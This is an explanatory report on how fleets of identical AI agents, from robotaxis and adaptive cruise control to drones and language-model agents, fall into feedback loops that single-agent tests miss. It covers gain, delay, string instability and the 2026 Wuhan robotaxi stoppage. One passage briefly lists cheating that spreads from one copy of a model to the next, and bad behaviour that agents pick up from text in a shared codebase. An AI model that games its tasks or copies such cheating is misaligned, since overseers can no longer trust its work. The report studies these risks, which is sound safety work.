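# Feedback Loops Among Fleets of Identical AI Agents

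## What a fleet of identical agents is and how feedback arises in it

A fleet of identical AI agents is a group of AI systems that run the same decision-making software in the same surroundings. One company's robotaxis (driverless taxis) form a fleet, since hundreds of them may drive around a city with the same software. Language-model agents also form a fleet when many of them run on one model and work on the same files. A language-model agent is a large language model that acts over several steps, often with tools and with messages from other agents. Fleets are common because software costs very little to copy. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of instances.

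Copies of the same software affect one another even if they never exchange messages. A robotaxi that stops in a lane changes the road for the robotaxi behind it, and an agent that edits a shared file changes what every other agent reads there. A group may therefore jam, oscillate or overload a shared resource even though each member passed its own tests.

### Policies, copies and loops

An agent's *policy* is the rule or model that turns what the agent observes into what it does. A thermostat's simple policy is to turn the heating on below 20 degrees and off above that. A robotaxi's policy is its driving software. A *copy* is one running instance of a policy, so two thermostats of the same make and setting run two copies of one policy. Copies can act differently at the same moment because they observe different things. The thermostat in a cold bedroom switches the heating on while an identical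 one in the kitchen leaves it off. A *fleet* is many copies of one policy in the same environment, such as all the lifts in an office tower that run on the same controller.

The *shared environment* is whatever several agents both observe and change, such as a road, a queue, a market, or a common file. The milk in an office fridge is a small example. Everyone checks how much is left, and everyone who takes some changes what the next person sees.

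In a *feedback loop*, the agents' actions change the environment, and that change alters the agents' later actions. Some loops amplify the initial change, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint hum, the loudspeaker plays it back louder, and the microphone picks it up again, so the sound becomes a howl within a second or two. Other loops damp the change. For example, when a room gets cold, a thermostat turns on the heating, which warms the room. Feedback is not in itself a fault, since most control engineering consists of building damping loops on purpose.

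The *gain* of a loop is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one step. If each pass through the microphone and loudspeaker makes the hum 10% stronger, the gain is 1.1. After *n* passes the hum is 1.1ⁿ times its original strength, or about 2.6 times after ten passes and 6.7 times after twenty. With a gain of 0.9, the same hum falls to about 12% of its original strength after twenty passes. Any disturbance, however small, grows as long as the gain stays above 1.

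*Delay* is the time between a change in the environment and the agents' response to it. In a shower with long pipes, for example, a bather turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further before the hot water from the first turn arrives, and then gets scalded.

### The set-up in symbols

Number the agents from 1 to *N*. At each step, agent *i* receives an observation, which is the part of the environment's current state that it can see from where it is, and acts on it:

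a_i = π(observation_i)

All the actions together then produce the next state of the environment:

next state = f(state, a_1, a_2, …, a_N)

The policy π has no subscript because every agent uses the same one, which is all "identical" means here. The function f stands for everything outside the agents, such as the physics of braking or the rules for processing a server's queue.

A single-agent test holds every input to f fixed except one agent's action. On a test track, the other cars are staged. In a simulator that replays recorded traffic, the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. A coding agent under test usually has the files to itself. Such a test can catch a loop between one agent and its surroundings, such as a program repeating the same failed step forever, but not a loop that runs through other copies. In deployment, agent 1 acts, its action alters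 what agents 2 to *N* observe, they respond under the same π, and their responses alter what agent 1 observes next. The policy's observations therefore depend on *N*, and a test with *N* = 1 samples only those that occur with a single agent.

A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Imagine a hall with several identical air-conditioning units that can both heat and cool. Let *x* be the gap between the temperature of the hall and the target. Once a minute each unit reads *x* and corrects a fraction *k* of it, so that a_i = −kx. With *N* units at work, the gap a minute later is

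next x = x − Nkx = (1 − Nk)x

and the gain of the loop is 1 − Nk. Let *k* be one tenth. A single unit has a gain of 0.9. It shrinks the gap by a tenth every minute and would pass any sensible test. Ten units have a gain of zero and close the gap in one minute, so here the extra copies help. Twenty-five units have a gain of −1.5. The minus sign means that the error changes direction at every step, and its size still grows by half each time: a hall that starts 2 degrees too warm is 3 degrees too cold after one minute and 4.5 degrees too warm after two. (Real units would reach the limit of their power, and the hall would then swing between hot and cold without getting worse.) The threshold lies at twenty units, where the gain is exactly −1 and the swing neither grows nor fades.

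The policy is the same in all these cases. Testing one unit alone would never show the swing, but an engineer who measured *k* on one unit and knew that the units' effects add up could have calculated it. Data from single-agent tests can therefore help predict a fleet's behavior, but only with a model of how the copies interact, and nobody has a model of a city street or a shared codebase as simple as the one for the hall.

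The units do not learn anything either. Hammond and colleagues describe a group of agents as a non-linear dynamical system, which is a set of equations for how several quantities change over time, where a small change can have a disproportionate effect. When the agents do not adapt, those quantities are the agents' actions and the state of the environment, and parameters such as neural network weights stay fixed. When the agents do adapt, their strategies change too. Adaptation adds ways for the system to become unstable, but a feedback loop can arise among identical agents even if their policy never changes.

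### Three kinds of failure that look alike

Many copies of one system can go wrong in three different ways, which a list of incidents often does not distinguish.

The simplest case is one agent's error repeated across the fleet. Suppose that driving software misreads a certain kind of road sign once in 10,000 trips. A fleet that makes 5,000 trips a day will misread that sign about once every two days, and the public will see a steady run of incidents. One copy's mistake does not make another's more likely. The number of errors rises in proportion to the number of trips, and a long enough test of one car would have exposed the problem.

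In a *common-cause failure*, one external fault makes many agents fail together, without any interaction between them. For example, when a power cut turns off every lamp on a street, no lamp causes another to go out.

A feedback loop can cause a failure only if the agents affect one another through the environment. For example, if one spectator at a football ground stands up for a better view, the people behind must stand to see anything. Without any cause outside the crowd, soon everyone in the section is standing, with no better view than before.

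One way to tell the cases apart is to imagine each copy in a separate city, with everything else unchanged. The repeated error continues at the same rate per trip. The common-cause failure still hits every copy at once, if they all still rely on the thing that broke. The failure from the feedback loop disappears. The remedy for the repeated error is a better policy, and the remedy for the common-cause failure is backups and less reliance on one component. The remedy for the feedback loop is to change how the copies respond to one another or how many of them share the same space.

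With language-model agents, common-cause failures are harder to distinguish from feedback loops because so much of the agents' environment is text that agents wrote. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes bad behaviour that passes from agent to agent from bad behaviour that many agents pick up from something in their shared environment, such as a passage in a company's common codebase. The second kind is a common-cause failure if an outsider planted the passage, but part of a feedback loop if an agent wrote it in response to what other agents had left there.

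### The Wuhan stoppage of March 2026

The clearest recent example of many identical agents failing at once is probably not a feedback loop. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city of Wuhan. Police began to receive calls at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said that at least 100 vehicles were affected, and the police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road and whose 20-minute journey took nearly two hours. The police reported no injuries, though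 videos showed other vehicles rear-ending some of the stationary cars.

The cause of the stoppage is still not public. Two days after the stoppage, the city's transport bureau promised to publish its findings. In late July, The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), a Bloomberg report, stated that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause. Apollo Go had still not named the trigger in early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

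The indirect evidence suggests a lost connection. An automated message in the car on the ring road cited a "network issue", and a customer-service agent gave another passenger a similar explanation by phone. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a breakdown in communication between the cars and the company's backend system was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese news portal, states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and that each then made a "minimal risk" manoeuvre by stopping where it was. The commentary gives no source for this, so it is the leading explanation but not an established one.

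If the explanation is right, Wuhan was a common-cause failure. An Apollo Go car alone in the city would have lost the same connection and stopped in the same way, and no account of the evening suggests that one car's stop caused another's. But the trigger is unknown, so a feedback loop can't be ruled out. For example, a server may have gone down because too many cars tried to reconnect at once, which would have looked the same from the street.

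The regulators' response fits the common-cause reading. They suspended new permits for driverless vehicles nationwide and told local governments to review their own operations, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), and permits resumed gradually after an industry-wide review ended in late June. 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, describes a draft national safety standard, completed on 16 June, that lets driverless cars use remote assistance (human staff who answer queries from vehicles about how to proceed) but forbids the driving system to depend on it. A car that loses its connection must reach a safe stop using only its onboard systems. This rule would make a repeat of Wuhan less likely if the connection was the cause, but it would do little to prevent cars from obstructing one another while every connection works.

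Apollo Go's return has been slow. According to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), residents of some outer districts could hail its cars again in August, but in November local authorities were still describing road tests to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, wrote that the closest parallel was probably the power cut that stalled Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025.

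### Destabilising dynamics as a class of risk

Hammond and colleagues class feedback loops under "destabilising dynamics", one of seven risk factors in their taxonomy of how groups of AI agents fail. These factors underlie three kinds of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Researchers who study groups of agents with game theory usually ask which equilibria exist, meaning states in which no agent would gain by changing its behaviour alone, and whether those states are good. Hammond and colleagues argue that this approach can miss problems, since a group may circle a good state, or move further away from it, without ever settling there. Destabilising dynamics also include cycles, chaos, and abrupt shifts in a group's behaviour after a small outside change.

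Hammond and colleagues' main historical example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume reached almost eight times its level at the same time on the previous day. Automated trading programs had entered a loop, each responding to price movements that the others helped cause, faster than their human overseers could react. The example is limited because the programs belonged to many firms and were not copies of one policy. Later studies also concluded that the programs did not start the crash but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances. The researchers suspect that the problem could become much larger if a handful of models made the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents.

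In 2025 that was more a forecast than a result. Most of the research they could draw on dealt with small, abstract games and simple learning programs, and they knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems. They also noted that developers built and tested AI systems in isolation. Anderson found in August 2026 that the documents developers publish about new models still contained very few tests of agents in groups. He bases the worry on a general rule that many safety properties do not compose, meaning that a group can lack a property that all its members have.

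The empirical question is whether copies of one policy can misbehave collectively even though each copy passes its tests alone. To count, the misbehaviour must not come from a defect that a longer single-agent test would have found, or from an external fault that hits every copy at once. The candidate mechanisms are a small slowdown that grows along a line of vehicles, agents overcorrecting together after a delay, identical agents crowding onto the same limited resource, robotaxis blocking one another and setting one another off, many simultaneous requests for remote assistance, the effect of group size on what language-model agents agree on, and cheating that spreads from one copy of a model to the next.

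## How a small slowdown grows along a line of identical followers

A phantom jam is a traffic jam that grows out of small variations in speed, with no accident, roadworks or bottleneck. Drivers on a busy motorway slow to a crawl for a minute and then speed up again, without seeing any cause. Researchers probably understand this problem better than any other that arises when agents share a policy. They can describe it with a short equation and produce it on demand with real cars.

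Suppose a line of cars is moving at one speed with equal gaps, and the first driver briefly lifts off the accelerator. The second car doesn't slow down soon enough, so by the time it matches the first car's speed, the gap is too short and it has to go even slower to widen it. The third driver therefore meets a deeper slowdown and responds in the same way. If this continues, a car far enough back has to stop. By then the first driver is far ahead, travelling at normal speed and unaware of the jam. Cars join the jam at the back and leave it at the front, so the jam moves backwards along the road.

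### Twenty-two cars on a circle

In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and his colleagues published a test of the view, held by some traffic engineers, that every jam starts at a bottleneck, even if nobody has found it. They used a circular track with no bottleneck. According to Futility Closet's *Traffic Waves* (2015), a popular account, they spaced 22 cars around the 230-metre track and asked the drivers to go as steadily as possible at 30 km/h while keeping a safe distance. Each car had about ten metres of track, including its own length, and a lap at that speed takes just under half a minute.

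Irregularities appeared within a couple of laps. A driver who had to brake would brake slightly too much, and the driver behind would do the same. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) reports that the full jam formed roughly ten minutes after the even start, or about twenty laps. The jam then travelled backwards around the circle at the same speed as jams on real motorways. In a later experiment, the group varied the number of cars. Traffic flowed freely at low densities, jammed at high ones, and could do either at densities in between.

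The drivers in the experiment had roughly similar habits but were not copies of one policy, so the experiment alone can't show whether the jam came from the habits they shared or from one or two bad drivers. The same jam appears in the mathematics when all the drivers are exactly alike, so shared habits are enough to cause it.

### The optimal-velocity model

Masako Bando and colleagues proposed the model in 1995. Every driver in it follows one rule:

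dv_n/dt = a[V(gap_n) − v_n]

Here v_n is the speed of car *n*, and dv_n/dt is its acceleration. The gap is the distance from the front of car *n* to the front of the car ahead. V gives the speed a driver would choose at a given gap. This speed is zero when the cars are almost touching and rises towards a top speed as the gap grows. The sensitivity *a* sets how strongly the driver corrects the difference between the chosen speed and the actual one. Its unit is "per second", and 1/a is roughly the time a correction takes. V and *a* together are the policy, which is the same for every car.

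Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, give values that fit observations on Japanese motorways. The sensitivity is 2.0 per second, and in metres and seconds the chosen speed is

V(gap) = 16.8 [tanh(0.0860(gap − 25)) + 0.913]

This S-shaped curve is zero at 7 metres, passes through 55 km/h at 25 metres, and levels off at about 116 km/h.

If all the cars have the same gap and drive at the speed V prescribes for it, nobody accelerates and the flow can in principle go on for ever. Whether it does so in practice depends on what happens to a small deviation. Write V′(gap) for the slope of the curve, meaning the change in chosen speed for each extra metre of gap. The steady flow is unstable when

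V′(gap) > a/2

When the slope is steep, a car that loses one metre of gap has to slow down a lot. When sensitivity is low, the car takes longer to slow down, and the gap keeps shrinking in the meantime. Either makes the car overshoot, and if the overshoot is large enough, the car behind receives a bigger disturbance than this one did. Helbing and Johansson (2008), in *On the Controversy around Daganzo's Requiem for and Aw-Rascle's Resurrection of Second-Order Traffic Flow Models*, derive the condition for this instability and point out that, for a given speed curve, only a quicker adjustment of speed can remove it. They also find that traffic tends to be unstable at medium densities. In very dense or very light traffic, speed hardly varies with the gap, so the slope is close to zero.

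In the Japanese figures, the slope peaks at 1.44 per second at a gap of 25 metres, while a/2 is 1.0. The slope exceeds a/2, making steady flow unstable, at gaps between about 18 and 32 metres, or speeds between about 22 and 89 km/h. That range covers most of what a commuter would call heavy but moving traffic.

The limit a/2 strictly applies only to a very long line. Helbing and Johansson do their calculation for *N* cars on a ring, and their formula gives a threshold of a/(1 + cos(2π/N)), which falls as *N* rises:

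| Cars on the ring | Steady flow is unstable if V′ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 2 | no value: always stable |
| 3 | 2a |
| 4 | a |
| 6 | 0.67a |
| 22 | 0.51a |
| very many | 0.5a |

The most dangerous disturbances are long, gentle waves, which do not fit on a short ring. With the Japanese figures and a spacing of 25 metres, the slope is 0.72a. Five such drivers on a ring would settle down after any small disturbance, but six of the same drivers would eventually jam. The number of copies decides the outcome, as it does with the air-conditioning units in the hall, although here each car responds only to the car in front and not to the combined effect of all the others.

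Once a jam has formed in the model, the speeds and gaps inside it depend only on *a* and V, not on the size or place of the original disturbance. An investigator therefore can't use the finished jam to identify the agent that set it off, and there may be no particular agent to blame.

### The gain from one car to the next

*String instability* is the growth of a disturbance as it passes from each vehicle to the one behind. The gain here is the size of a follower's speed change divided by the size of the speed change of the car ahead. The gains multiply from car to car, as they did with each pass of the microphone's hum. A line is string stable if no disturbance grows on its way to the back.

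Take a gain of 1.1 and test it with two cars. The leader slows by 1 m/s for a few seconds, and the follower slows by 1.1 m/s. The follower keeps a safe distance and returns to its cruising speed. It has slowed by 0.1 m/s more than the leader, about a third of a kilometre per hour, which no passenger would feel and which a test engineer could easily put down to noise in the instruments. The car passes. In a line of identical cars, though, the dip reaches 6.7 m/s, or 24 km/h, at the twentieth follower. By the thirtieth it is over 17 m/s, enough to stop traffic that was moving at 60 km/h. (A real car can't slow to less than a standstill, so the multiplication holds only while the disturbance is fairly small.)

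A car does not have one gain for all occasions, since it responds differently to a quick jolt and to a slow swell. For the optimal-velocity model without any extra reaction delay, Bando and colleagues' formula for the gain reduces to

gain = 1 / √(1 + (ω/V′)² − 2ω²/(aV′) + (ω²/(aV′))²)

where ω is the frequency of the leader's speed changes in radians per second. A little algebra shows that the gain is above 1 whenever ω² is smaller than a(2V′ − a). Such frequencies exist only if V′ is greater than a/2, so the condition for growth from car to car is the same as the condition for a jam on a long ring.

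With the Japanese figures, this formula gives a maximum gain of only 1.05, for speed changes that repeat about every seven seconds. At that rhythm, each driver makes the speed changes of the car in front 5% larger, so twenty drivers in a row multiply a disturbance by about 2.7, and a hundred multiply it more than a hundredfold. Because the drivers are identical, they all amplify this rhythm most, so each one enlarges a wave that the drivers ahead have already enlarged.

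### Road tests of adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a set speed on an open road and at a set distance behind a slower car. It is far simpler than a robotaxi's software, but several cars of the same make and model using ACC are a fleet in the strict sense. In *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers and found that none was string stable.

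Most of the tests used two cars. The lead car followed a set pattern of speeds, such as alternating between 55 and 49 mph or briefly slowing by 6 to 20 mph, and the test car followed it using ACC. The team used the recordings to estimate each system's driving rule, fitting a variant of Bando's equation in which the car also responds to the difference in speed between itself and the car ahead, and its sensor readings are delayed. The fitted delays ranged from about 0.15 to just under 1 second. In the fitted models, all seven systems were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances the driver could select.

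The team then checked the result with seven real cars of the same make, model and year, which followed a lead car at 50 mph with their ACC on the closest following setting. The lead car braked to 44 mph, a dip of 6 mph (10 km/h). Each follower braked harder than the car in front of it, and by the seventh the dip had grown to 25 mph (40 km/h). That car fell below its ACC's minimum operating speed, so the system switched off and the driver took over. The average gain was therefore about 1.23 per car.

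This is close to the kind of failure this report covers. Each of the seven cars worked as designed, and on seven separate roads none of them would have produced a dip of 25 mph. No outside fault affected them all at once. The failure could have been foreseen from two-car data if someone had measured the gain and worked out what it implied for a longer line, but the prediction was too mild. In simulation, the fitted model of this car amplified the dip less than the real cars did, and the last simulated car kept its ACC on. Simulated lines of other car models gave quite different results. With one model, the ACC began to switch off once the line was longer than four cars, and with another it stayed on in every line of up to fifteen.

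The tests leave some doubt about how much ACC worsens real traffic. Gunter and colleagues did not test human drivers in the same way, and they acknowledge that ACC may still amplify disturbances less than people do. The same group's earlier paper, *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), also found string instability in a 2015 luxury electric car, but moderately long lines of that car could damp some kinds of disturbance. The 2018 models are also eight years old, and later software may well behave differently.

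Automated cars can be designed to avoid this instability. Control theorists have long known that a line of cars is unstable when each car tries to keep a fixed distance in metres from the one ahead, unless the cars also exchange messages. A line in which each car keeps a fixed gap in seconds can be stable if the designer chooses the settings well. Gunter and colleagues cite several stable designs, but the cars on sale in 2018 did not achieve that stability.

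### One car that damps the wave

By the same arithmetic, one follower that reacts less strongly could stop the growth. When followers differ, the overall growth is the product of their gains, so one car with a gain of 0.5 is enough to cancel the growth from seven cars with a gain of 1.1. Stern, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), using a copy of Sugiyama's experiment. They put 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane ring 260 metres around and controlled the speed of just one.

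A car can smooth a wave by driving at the average speed of the traffic, which takes it the same distance in the same time. It lets a gap open when the car ahead speeds up, then closes the gap instead of braking when that car slows down. In the first run, a controller called FollowerStopper did this by holding a set speed while the gap was above 6 metres. Between 4.5 and 6 metres it blended in the speed of the car ahead, and below 4.5 metres it commanded a stop. These distances grew when the car was closing in fast.

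With humans driving all the cars, a wave appeared after 79 seconds. The team switched the controller on at 126 seconds and raised its set speed in steps. At 7.5 m/s, almost exactly the average speed of the traffic, the standard deviation of the cars' speeds was 81% lower than in the uncontrolled wave. Fuel use fell from 24.6 to 14.1 litres per 100 km, and hard braking fell from 8.58 to 0.12 events per vehicle per kilometre. The ring also carried 14% more cars per hour. When the team raised the set speed to 8 m/s, the controlled car kept catching up with the car ahead and had to brake, and the wave returned. It subsided when they went back to 7.5 m/s and reappeared when they switched the controller off.

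In a second run, a trained human driver did the same job, with an observer calling out the target speed, and roughly halved the variation in speed. In a third, a different controller worked without an observer by averaging its car's speed over the last 38 seconds, about one lap. It cut the variation by 55%, though slightly fewer cars got round per hour than before. The smoothing therefore came from a better following rule rather than from automation itself, and it was enough for one car in twenty to use that rule.

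These percentages somewhat overstate the method's effect, because they compare the uncontrolled wave with the best stretch of each controlled run. When the team returned to 7.5 m/s in the first run, the variation in speed fell by about 66% rather than 81%. The team also told the other drivers to close any gap that opened in front of them, so that nobody else would smooth the wave. This instruction may have made the waves worse than ordinary drivers would.

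The ring itself also helps the controlled car, because a wave comes back on every lap and the car has another chance to weaken it. On a straight road, a wave passes the car once and then moves back through the traffic behind. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) explains that the first car on a ring also responds to the last, but on a motorway it does so only if it receives information about the traffic behind. Roads with several lanes add another difficulty, because other drivers can move into gaps.

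### The Nashville trial

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium made the largest attempt to smooth waves on a real motorway, putting 100 specially equipped cars into the traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville for a working week. The cars drove over 22,000 miles. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the control system, which had two layers. A central planner estimated the state of the traffic and sent each car a target speed over the mobile network. A controller on board used the car's own sensors to follow the target safely. The planner also had to compensate for its outside source of traffic data, which ran about three minutes late.

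Some of the onboard controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes them in detail. Unlike a usual single-agent test, the training scored the car partly on the traffic behind it. The simulated car followed a recording of a real driver on the same motorway and led a line of simulated human drivers whose settings made them string unstable. The reward penalised the average fuel use of the simulated vehicles, as well as harsh acceleration by the car and gaps that were too short or too long. A policy that merely passed the wave on would therefore have scored badly, even if the car itself drove safely. Lee and colleagues note that commercial cruise control has had other priorities, mainly safety and comfort.

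Published results from the road are more modest than those from the ring. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced both the oscillations in speed over time and the differences in speed between vehicles. They could measure this because cameras above the motorway recorded every vehicle on the section. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (brainai-pro.pages.dev, 2025), a second-hand summary of a blog post by the Berkeley part of the team, gives an energy saving of 15–20% around the controlled cars. This figure deserves less weight than the ring results, both because it is second-hand and because nobody could repeat the same morning's traffic on Interstate 24 without the 100 cars, whereas on the ring the team could switch the controller on and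 off within one run. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test* introduces the papers on the trial that the consortium published in the journal *IEEE Control Systems* in February 2025.

Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician who helped to lead the project, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the cars "will not eliminate congestion" but would make journeys steadier and reduce fuel use. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday morning recordings from Interstate 24, made between May and July 2024, which show that stop-and-go waves were still frequent there after the trial.

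The trial supports only the claim that a small number of cars with a low gain can calm a line of cars with a high gain. It was not a success for identical agents, because the 100 cars were of three makes with different sensors and different access to the brakes and accelerator, they ran more than one kind of controller, and human drivers surrounded them.

### What carries over to other agents

Gains multiply along any line of agents in which each one responds to the one before it and the size of the response can be measured. This includes delivery robots in single file on a pavement and software agents that pass a figure along, though the numbers differ from those for cars. If each agent in a chain adjusts a sales forecast based on its predecessor's, and answers a rise of 10% with a rise of 11%, it has a gain of 1.1. A reviewer who looked at any one step would find the adjustment reasonable.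 As with cars, a useful test is to change the input slightly, measure the change in the output, and check whether the ratio of output change to input change is above 1. Testing a long chain directly is better, because two-car data underestimated the growth in Gunter and colleagues' line of eight.

The threshold of a/2 does not apply to other kinds of chain, because it depends on how speed and distance are linked on a road. Another kind of chain will have its own threshold or none. The gain is also hard to define when agents pass on text. If one language-model agent summarises another's summary, a mistake may vanish at the next step, survive unchanged or turn into a different mistake, and no single quantity grows by 10% each time. Somebody would first have to choose what to measure, such as the number of false statements in each version, and the gain might depend on that choice.

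Many agents can also see more than their immediate predecessor's output. A driver who notices brake lights five cars ahead can slow early and gently, and Gunter and colleagues cite road experiments in which cars that exchanged messages achieved string stability. Similarly, an agent with access to both the original document and the latest summary can correct any drift that has built up, if it checks the original.

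Damping the wave requires slack. Stern and colleagues' controlled car absorbed it by letting the gap ahead grow and shrink while the car's speed stayed steady. A warehouse can absorb a disturbance with spare stock, and a task queue can use spare time. An agent that must pass on all its work immediately has no slack to use.

In a line of cars on an open road, each car affects only the cars behind it, so the car at the front is never caught in the jam it started. But when agents all watch one shared signal, such as a price or the length of a queue, each agent's response affects all the others at once and also feeds back to itself.

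## How delay makes agents overcorrect together

When agents all get late readings of the same quantity, they can overshoot their target as a group, even if each one makes only small, sensible corrections. The corrections add up before any of them shows in the readings.

For example, a water tank might have several identical pumps, each able to add or drain water. They all read one gauge, which shows the level as it was a second ago. One pump changes the level so slowly that the delay hardly matters, but sixteen pumps change it enough in a second to make the reading badly wrong.

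### The equation for a late correction

Let x(t) be the gap between the water level and its target at time *t*, counted as positive when the level is too high. Each pump drains water in proportion to the gap it reads, with strength *k*, and its reading is τ seconds old. The effects of *N* pumps add up, so

dx/dt = −N k x(t − τ)

where dx/dt is the rate at which the gap changes. With no delay the gap always closes smoothly, and extra pumps only close it faster. (The air-conditioning units in the hall overshot with an up-to-date thermometer because each made a whole minute's correction from one reading.)

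With a delay, the thing to look for is a swing that neither grows nor fades. Suppose the gap follows x(t) = cos(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. Its rate of change is then −ω sin(ωt). If the delay is exactly a quarter of a cycle, the gauge shows cos(ωt − π/2), which equals sin(ωt), and the equation becomes

−ω sin(ωt) = −N k sin(ωt)

This holds if ω = Nk. A quarter of a cycle lasts π/(2ω) seconds, so the steady swing occurs when τ = π/(2Nk), or

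N k τ = π/2 ≈ 1.57

At this limit, when the water passes through its target level, the gauge still shows the peak from a quarter of a cycle earlier, so the pumps work their hardest and push the level past the target.

Below π/2 every swing eventually fades, and above it swings grow. *Delay Differential Equations*, a set of university lecture notes, finds such limits for a broader family of equations by trying solutions of the form e^(λt) and working out when they stop shrinking. Up to a lower threshold of 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap can close without any overshoot. This threshold follows from a theorem on small delays that Cook explains in *Differential equation with a small delay*.

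Now let *k* be 0.1 per second and τ one second, and suppose the gap was steady before the pumps started:

| Pumps | Nkτ | What happens to the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | halves about every 6 seconds, with no overshoot |
| 4 | 0.4 | overshoots by less than 0.1%, then settles |
| 10 | 1.0 | overshoots by half the original gap, then settles |
| 15 | 1.5 | swings, each about 12% smaller than the last |
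| 16 | 1.6 | swings, each about 5% larger than the last |
| 20 | 2.0 | swings, each about 91% larger than the last |

Every row uses the same policy. A short test could easily miss the difference between fifteen pumps and sixteen, because with sixteen a swing takes almost a minute to double. With twenty, a swing nearly doubles every four seconds until the pumps reach their maximum flow.

Only the product of the three quantities matters, so halving either the delay or *k* raises the largest safe number of pumps from fifteen to thirty-one. For the same reason, one pump with a strength of 1.6 behaves exactly like sixteen with a strength of 0.1. An engineer could therefore find the limit with a single pump by turning up its strength, provided that the pumps' effects add up and every pump reads the same gauge.

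### Drones that were stable alone

Flying robots have shown the same problem outdoors. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues, 2014) describes a flock of up to ten quadcopters that steered themselves with no central computer. Each drone broadcast its position and velocity, and all followed the same rules: keep away from close neighbours, match their velocity, and stay with the group. With ten drones in the air, this information typically arrived about 0.4 seconds late, and sometimes whole seconds late. A drone's actual velocity also lagged about 1.5 seconds behind the velocity its software set.

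The team had tuned each drone to respond slowly so that it wouldn't overshoot when flying alone, and a single drone followed a moving target stably in moderate wind. In a flock, however, they found that the slower response added to the delay and chaotic oscillations could appear, which they compare to phantom jams on motorways. Most of the lag came from the drones' inertia, infrequent GPS updates and the reaction time of the hardware, and the tuning accounted for only a minor part. Still, an adjustment that improved the behaviour of one drone made a group of copies behave worse.

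The oscillation came mainly from the rule that prevents collisions. Two drones that get too close move apart, but each reacts to where the other was a moment ago, so both keep retreating after the gap is wide enough. Other rules then pull them back. Weakening the repulsion would reduce the oscillation, but it would also make collisions more likely.

Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues (2013), in *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots*, countered the effects of delay mainly with a friction-like term that reduces differences in velocity between neighbours. They tested it on ten simulated drones that received each other's data a second late. Without the friction, the drones oscillated on the way to their target. Stronger friction made the flight steadier but the flock slower to arrive, and with extremely strong friction the drones hardly left their starting positions. The real drones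 also calculated the velocity they would need about a second ahead, to allow for their slow response. In a 20-minute flight with nine quadcopters, small oscillations appeared near the edges of the flying area and quickly died out.

Scaling up took four more years. In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments* (2018), Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues acknowledge that the drones had oscillated quite a lot in the earlier flights and that the method did not work above 4 m/s. Their new rule limited the difference in velocity between two drones according to the distance they had left to brake. It had eleven adjustable settings, too many to tune by hand, so the team used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly keeps and varies the best candidates. For each flying speed, the search ran 15,000 simulations of 100 drones with a one-second delay, and scored each on the whole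 flock's behaviour, including collisions and how well the drones matched velocities.

The search produced a softer repulsion that starts further away, whereas the team had expected a strong push at short range. In simulations at 4 m/s, the average agreement between the drones' velocities, on a scale where 1 means identical directions, rose from 0.63 with the old method to 0.92. The team then flew 30 real drones at up to 8 m/s without collisions or serious oscillations. For these flights they raised the friction above the simulated optimum, accepting more sluggish motion. Vásárhelyi and colleagues warn that even a slightly mistuned flock soon fails. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (Balázs, 2023), a later paper from the same Budapest group, reports a flight of 100 autonomous drones within a circle of 125 metres' radius.

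A condition of the same form applies to drones, but the limit of π/2 does not carry over, because drones react to many moving neighbours instead of one gauge. *Collective motion patterns of swarms with delay coupling* (2016) finds that a swarm can no longer travel steadily when the product of the strength of the robots' attraction to one another, the number of robots in contact and the delay gets too large. *Delay Induced Swarm Pattern Bifurcations in Mixed Reality Experiments* (2020) reports a related change in experiments that mixed real and simulated robots. With delays of roughly 3.5 to 4.8 seconds, a swarm that had spread out into a ring bunched up and circled together.

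### Swarm results from 2025 and 2026

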